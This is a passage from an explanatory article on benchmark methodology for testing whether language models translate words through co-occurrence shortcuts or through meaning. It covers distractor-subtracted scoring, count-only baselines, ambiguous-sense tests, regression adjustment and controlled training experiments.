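Word pairs grouped using counts from one corpus may be in the wrong groups for a model trained on different data. If 20% of the pairs in each group belong in the other, true accuracies of 90% and 30% would be measured as 78% and 42%, shrinking the gap from 60 points to 36. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model with secret training data doesn't use a shortcut.

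A matched test includes unusually many common words that rarely appear with their translations, so its overall average is a poor guide to how well a model would do on a typical dictionary or web page. To estimate typical performance, researchers can measure accuracy on a separate random sample of words, grouped by both marginal frequency and co-occurrence, and weight each group by its share of the intended vocabulary. For example, if 70% of a specialist dictionary consisted of low-count pairs, model A's expected accuracy on it would be 48%.

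## Scoring rules and baselines that expose the shortcut

A matched word list can show that a model does worse on pairs that seldom appear together, but not why. To narrow down the reasons, researchers can change the scoring rule, compare the model with a program that only counts words, or add items where the most strongly associated word is the wrong answer. They can also adjust statistically for word frequency or control what the model trains on.

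### Subtracting the distractors

He and colleagues start with the probability of each token in the listed translation, given the prompt and the tokens before it. They combine these into a per-token average (a geometric mean):

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If a translation has two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.09 and its square root is 0.3.

The later tokens of a word are easy to predict because the earlier ones reveal most of it. If a model splits the French "papillon" (butterfly) into "pap" and "illon", the scoring procedure supplies "pap" before it measures the probability of "illon". A model can therefore give "illon" a high probability even if it would never have produced "pap".

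To correct for this, the team subtracts the average probability of the same translation when each of the nine distractors replaces the source word. DeepSeek generated the distractors to somewhat resemble the source word. The team draws the prompt's five solved examples at random from the dataset. It measures the translation's probability five times for the source word and for each distractor, then averages the results, so one item takes 50 measurements.

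These invented pairs show what the subtraction does.

| What the model has learned | After the source word | Average after the distractors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-memorised pair | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| A rarely seen pair | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Only the topic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

A common Chinese word is fairly likely after the label "Chinese:" whatever the English word is, and the subtraction removes this general probability. It also removes part of the association with the topic. If the distractors for "beef" include "pork" and "chicken", a model that has only learned to associate 牛肉 with food will give it about the same probability after each English word and score about zero. Less closely related distractors would leave more of the topic association in the score.

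Only the link between this source word and this translation remains. A high score therefore shows that the model distinguishes "beef" from similar words when it predicts 牛肉. It doesn't show whether the model uses meaning or a memorised pair, since a memorised pair can score very well.

The score can also depend more on the choice of test words than accuracy does. Suppose the model gets both the well-memorised and the rarely seen pairs right, because no other word is more probable than the correct translation. Its accuracy is 100% with any mix of the two, but its average score is 0.47 if 80% of the pairs are well memorised and 0.23 if only 20% are.

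That sensitivity is useful when a model gets nearly everything right, because the score can still show a gap between high-count and low-count pairs. He and colleagues had both scores and counts for their words but published only the comparison of counts with internal processing.

The subtraction was meant to correct for long words, but it does little. A one-token translation with a probability of 0.1 after the source word and 0.001 after the distractors scores 0.099. Adding a second token with a probability of 0.9 in every case changes the geometric means to 0.3 and 0.03 and raises the score to 0.27, even though the model is no better at choosing the word. Dividing the total probabilities instead of subtracting the means would cancel the easy token and give a ratio of 100 for both translations. Since rare words usually take more tokens, the bonus for length may hide part of a gap between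 common and rare pairs.

### A translator that only counts

A count-only baseline shows what score a program can get on the same test without a language model. For each source word, it picks the target-language word with the highest co-occurrence count or PMI. *word2word* (Choe, Park and Kim, 2019) used such methods to build dictionaries from translated film subtitles, covering 62 languages and 3,564 language pairs, with each direction counted separately.

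Raw counts work badly because words such as "the" appear in almost every sentence. PMI corrects for how common each candidate is. With the source word fixed, ranking by PMI is the same as ranking by:

log(joint count) − log(frequency of the candidate)

Neither method deals with indirect association. "Apple" often appears with "juice", so its translated sentences often contain "jus", the French for "juice". To correct for this, Choe and colleagues subtract what the neighbouring words would predict:

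score(y) = p(y | x) − Σ p(y | x′) × p(x′ | x)

Here p(y | x) is the share of sentences containing the source word x whose translations contain the candidate y. The sum is over the words x′ that appear alongside x, each weighted by how likely it is to appear there. In this invented example, "apple" has two equally likely neighbours, "the" and "juice".

| French candidate | Share with "apple" | Share with "the" | Share with "juice" | Corrected score |
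|---|---|---|---|---|
| la (the) | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0.10 |
| pomme (apple) | 70% | 1% | 19% | 0.60 |
| jus (juice) | 30% | 1% | 79% | −0.10 |

The raw count would pick "la". The correction picks "pomme", because the neighbours don't explain why it appears.

Choe and colleagues tested the three methods on 1,500 words per direction from MUSE. The table gives the share of words for which each method's first choice was right.

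| Direction | Sentence pairs | Raw count | PMI | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 61.4 million | 22.3% | 72.7% | 82.4% |
| English to French | 41.8 million | 18.7% | 73.9% | 83.6% |
| English to Russian | 25.9 million | 3.3% | 32.8% | 66.7% |
| English to Chinese | 4.8 million | 5.4% | 24.8% | 56.0% |

A program with no access to meaning can translate more than 80% of the words in a standard test. An equal score by a language model on the same words does not show that the model has learned more than it could from co-occurrence.

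The corrected method's mistakes show how association can fail as a way to translate. The method correctly translates "committee" as "comité", but its second choice is "éthique", presumably from ethics committees. For "whether", its first choice is "plaise", a form of the verb "to please". For "spread", it gives "dispersez-vous", an order to spread out that one would expect in films. For the name "Hobbs", it gives "Hobbs" first, followed by "Abigail", "Garret" and "Jacob".

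Some tests also need a copying baseline, which repeats the source word as its answer. Choe and colleagues found that 80% of the pairs in MUSE's English–Vietnamese test matched a word with itself, such as "Suzuki" with "Suzuki". In a second experiment, they replaced the answer key for the non-European languages with translations from Google Translate.

#### Reading the margin

The margin between a model and the baseline is most informative when reported separately for high-count and low-count pairs. Both models below are hypothetical.

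| Pairs | Count-only baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High counts | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Low counts | 10% | 15% | 60% |

The five-point margin on high-count pairs is weak evidence about either model, since a model that translates through meaning would also get most of these words right. On low-count pairs, model B is 50 points ahead, so it must have some source of information other than co-occurrence. It may have learned the words from separate texts in each language or be using similar spellings.

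Model A's small margin on low-count pairs is consistent with a shortcut, but a weak model that never learned those words would have the same margin. Mistakes shared with a co-occurrence baseline would be better evidence. If both translate "whether" as "plaise", model A is probably relying on similar associations.

#### Subtitles and web pages

A baseline built on parallel text is much stronger than one built on web documents. Subtitle sentences are short, and each comes with its translation, so a word's true equivalent is one of only a few candidates. A bilingual web page may contain hundreds of different words in each language, and most such pages don't translate anything. Even on subtitles, raw counts gave the right translation for fewer than a quarter of the words in the table above, so they would probably do worse on web pages. A model may beat a web-page baseline by a large margin only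 because raw counts favor common words like "la".

A parallel-text baseline also uses information about which sentences correspond, which the model may not have had, so a model can score below it and still translate through meaning. The fairest comparison for detecting a shortcut uses PMI or the corrected score instead of raw counts, computed on the model's own training data, divided into the same sequences as in training. This takes more work than counting only the listed pairs, because the program needs a count for every possible translation.

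A model that beats this baseline may still be using co-occurrence, because it can pick out the one useful menu among many unrelated pages, while the baseline treats every co-occurrence alike.

### Sentences that call for the less common translation

A model that relies on memorised pairs should do poorly when the correct translation of a word is a less common one. *DIBIMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) contains 667 English sentences, each with an ambiguous word, and lists good and bad translations of that word in eight languages. For "shot" in "He poured a shot of whiskey", for example, the German "Gläschen" (a small glass) is good and "Injektion" is bad.

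The study tested 22 translation systems and language models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Average accuracy was 34.5 percentage points lower for senses ranked ninth or lower in frequency than for words' most common senses. When the systems chose a wrong sense, it was a more common one 76% of the time. A random wrong choice would be a more common sense a little under half the time, since the words had 10.6 senses on average and the correct one ranked 5.4th on average. The scoring raises the 76% figure somewhat, because it assigns a wrong translation that fits several senses to the most common of them.

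The results are consistent with a shortcut but don't establish one. Martelli and colleagues ranked the senses by their frequency in a hand-labelled English corpus, not by how often each translation appeared with the English word. A system may do badly on a rare sense because it has rarely processed that sense in any language. The accuracy figures also leave out answers that matched neither list, which averaged 38% across systems.

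Newer models may do considerably better. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, found that the best models chose the right sense of an English word from a list of definitions about 95% of the time. Choosing from a list is easier than producing a translation. But if a model can tell the senses apart in English, it is harder to excuse a failure where it chooses the common translation in every sentence.

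Philippov and colleagues also found that people disagree about the hardest items. Agreement among three lexicographers was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose when the team merged closely related senses. A translation test should therefore use distinctions as clear as the one between a drink and an injection, or errors in the answer key may look like shortcuts.

#### ChiKhaPo's words in context

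One task in ChiKhaPo gives the model a sentence and asks what one word in it means. It covers 525 languages, compared with 2,746 for words on their own. The table gives average accuracy for translation into English.

| Model | Word alone | Word in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | 4.8% | 29.0% |
| Aya-23-8B | 4.8% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 4.1% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 2.8% | 12.2% |
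| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 9.0% | 3.8% |

Chang and Bafna conclude that models benefit from the context, but they caution that the two tasks use different vocabularies. The tasks also cover different languages, and those with enough text to supply sentences are probably easier. Limiting the comparison to Indo-European languages reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In that comparison, Aya-101 still rises from 27.4% to 49.1%, while Llama-3.1-8B rises only from 29.3% to 31.2%.

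We can learn little about shortcuts from either result, because ChiKhaPo's dictionaries don't separate a word's senses. If a sentence is about a river bank, the translation for a financial bank also counts as correct. A model can therefore ignore the sentence and still get the item right.

The marking is lenient in other ways. Chang and Bafna checked 121 answers by hand and found that the program had wrongly accepted 10.7% of them, compared with 2.5% for words alone. Asked to define "auto" (car) in one English word, a model answered with cars, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles, scooters, mopeds and motorbikes. The program accepted this because the list included "cars", although a model that knew only the topic could have given the same answer.

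#### Finding suitable items

Translators' corrections are one source of test items on which the usual translation fails. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) draws on English-to-German machine translations in which a human editor replaced one dictionary translation of a term with another, and sets aside 2,000 of these examples for testing. These items are hard for the systems that made the mistakes, but may not be hard for a model with a different default translation. *DMDTEval* (2025) uses words whose translation depends on the subject area and measures accuracy on those words alone.

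To turn either collection into a test for shortcuts, a researcher would count how often each possible translation appears with the source word. The useful items are those where the wrong translation has the higher count.

Passing such a test shows that the model uses the sentence and doesn't just give the source word's most frequent partner. It may still be using association, because "whiskey" is a strong clue to "Gläschen". In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) use the term "attractors" for words that pull a translation towards one sense. They measure the pull with counts and a version of PMI, and average it over the words in the sentence. They also insert attractors for the wrong sense. Similarly, one could change the test sentence to "The nurse poured a shot of whiskey". The right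 translation would stay the same, but "nurse" would favour the injection sense.

#### Meanings that conflict with the usual pair

Researchers can also redefine a word so that its usual translation is wrong. When Wu and colleagues did this with Mandarin words, the models followed the new definitions in 85.9% of answers when the sentence suited the new meaning and in 64.3% when it suited the old one. Replacing "means" with "may mean" in the prompt lowered the overall rate from 75.1% to 57.3%.

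These results show that a model can give a translation other than the one it has stored, but not what it relies on when the prompt contains no alternative. The model can also copy the new translation, since it is printed in the prompt. Seven of the nine models gave the new meaning in most answers even when instructed to ignore it.

A word's English translation can also mislead a model about what the word means. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) translated 100 English words with many senses into nine languages and asked models for five meanings of each translation. One model used the French "cravate", which means only a necktie, for something that ties trees together, as if it had every sense of the English "tie". Depending on the model, 20% to 41% of the meanings were not in dictionaries of the target language, and about 70%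 of those were in English dictionaries.

A model might make this mistake because it has memorised "tie" and "cravate" as a pair, or because it represents meanings in a way that follows English too closely. Some words also have fewer than five meanings, so the task forces even an accurate model to give false ones.

### Strong associates as wrong options

In a multiple-choice test, the wrong options can be words that often appear with the source word but don't translate it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which discusses a similar situation, calls a wrong candidate a shortcut if its pairing was more frequent in pretraining than the correct pairing.

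For "bronchitis", the options might be 支气管炎 (bronchitis) and 咳嗽 (cough). The counts here are invented.

| Option | Documents with "bronchitis" | Documents in total | Share that contain "bronchitis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 支气管炎 (bronchitis) | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| 咳嗽 (cough) | 90 | 30,000 | 0.3% |

A model that follows raw co-occurrence counts picks "cough". One that corrects for how common each word is, as PMI does, picks the right answer without using the meaning of either word. A harder test would need a wrong option with both a higher count and a higher PMI than the translation. Such options should be easiest to find for translation pairs that rarely appear together, which are also the pairs that matter most.

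The order of the options should vary because it can affect the answer, as earlier work cited by Philippov and colleagues found for lists of definitions. A model that passes has shown that it can choose a translation over a more strongly associated word, but it may be unable to produce that translation without a list of options.

### Adjusting the score by regression

Regression can adjust for marginal frequency after the test, without a matched word list. The logistic regression introduced earlier can also estimate what the model would score if every pair had the same co-occurrence count.

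Suppose the coefficient for co-occurrence is 0.3, and the model has an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, of translating a pair whose count plus one is 1,000. If another pair has equally common words but its count plus one is 10, the regression divides the odds by 100 to the power 0.3, which is about 4. The odds fall to about 1 to 1, which is a chance of about 50%.

Wu and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which gives each model, word and category its own starting level, to account for repeated words and models. In this regression, the odds that a model would adopt a new meaning were 2.1 times as high for infrequent Mandarin words as for frequent ones (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 2.6). The frequency of the new meaning, judged by how common its usual Mandarin word is, made no significant difference.

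Their regression doesn't include co-occurrence. A word-translation study could add the three counts that Körner and colleagues used, as long as each count covers the same stretch of training. The regression should also include token overlap, word class and the number of accepted translations.

A coefficient near zero, with a narrow confidence interval, would suggest that co-occurrence adds little once the analysis accounts for frequency. But errors in the counts tend to pull the coefficient towards zero too, so an unreliable search, or one that mostly finds documents without translations, could make a model appear free of shortcuts. If the test has few common words with low co-occurrence counts, the estimate for such pairs is mostly extrapolation. A clearly positive coefficient isn't proof of a shortcut either, since pairs that often appear together may be easier for unmeasured reasons.

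### Keeping chosen pairs apart in training

Controlled training avoids the problem of unmeasured differences between words. Earlier experiments removed whole bilingual documents, which affects thousands of words at once and can make the model less reliable at answering in the right language. A more precise experiment would keep most bilingual text and only prevent the words in chosen translation pairs from appearing together.

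A team could divide 400 translation pairs at random into two sets and train two models. In the first model's training data, the two words of a set 1 pair would never appear in the same sequence. In the second model's data, the two words of a set 2 pair would never do so. Each pair would then appear together in only one model's training data.

When the team removed a passage containing both words, it would add passages containing each word separately to keep each word's overall frequency the same. The search for passages to remove would have to cover inflected forms and synonyms, or some pairs would still appear together.

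If the models translated 70% of pairs correctly when the words had appeared together and 55% when they had not, the 15-point difference would be an effect of co-occurrence. Random assignment makes it unlikely that concreteness, spelling or frequency explains the difference. It would still include anything the models learned about meaning from passages containing both words, so it would be an upper limit on the effect of memorised pairs.

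If accuracy were the same, the models could evidently learn these pairs from separate texts, at least when other bilingual text connects the two languages. This wouldn't prove that a model ignores the pairs it has memorised.

Research on how models learn facts suggests another condition to test. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them. Models could apply facts more generally when they learned them from text that only implied them than from ordinary narrative. For translation, the equivalent might be a passage that uses "beef" and describes the meat in Chinese without using 牛肉. The study further trained existing models and did not test translation, so the result may not carry over to pretraining or to word pairs.

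### What a benchmark report should state

- The training corpus or proxy behind the counts, the search tool, and the unit of text.
- The accuracy and number of items in each frequency and co-occurrence group, for each translation direction, with zero counts shown separately.
- The full prompt, how the researchers chose the solved examples, and how much the score varied between repeats.
- The accepted answers, and the share of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers in a sample checked by hand.
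- For probability scores, the averages before and after subtracting the distractors, the number of tokens in each translation, and ordinary accuracy.
- The scores of a count-only baseline and a copying baseline on the same items, and the text used to build the count-only baseline.
- The results on items where the strongest association gives the wrong answer.
- For any regression, the variables it includes and the confidence interval for co-occurrence.
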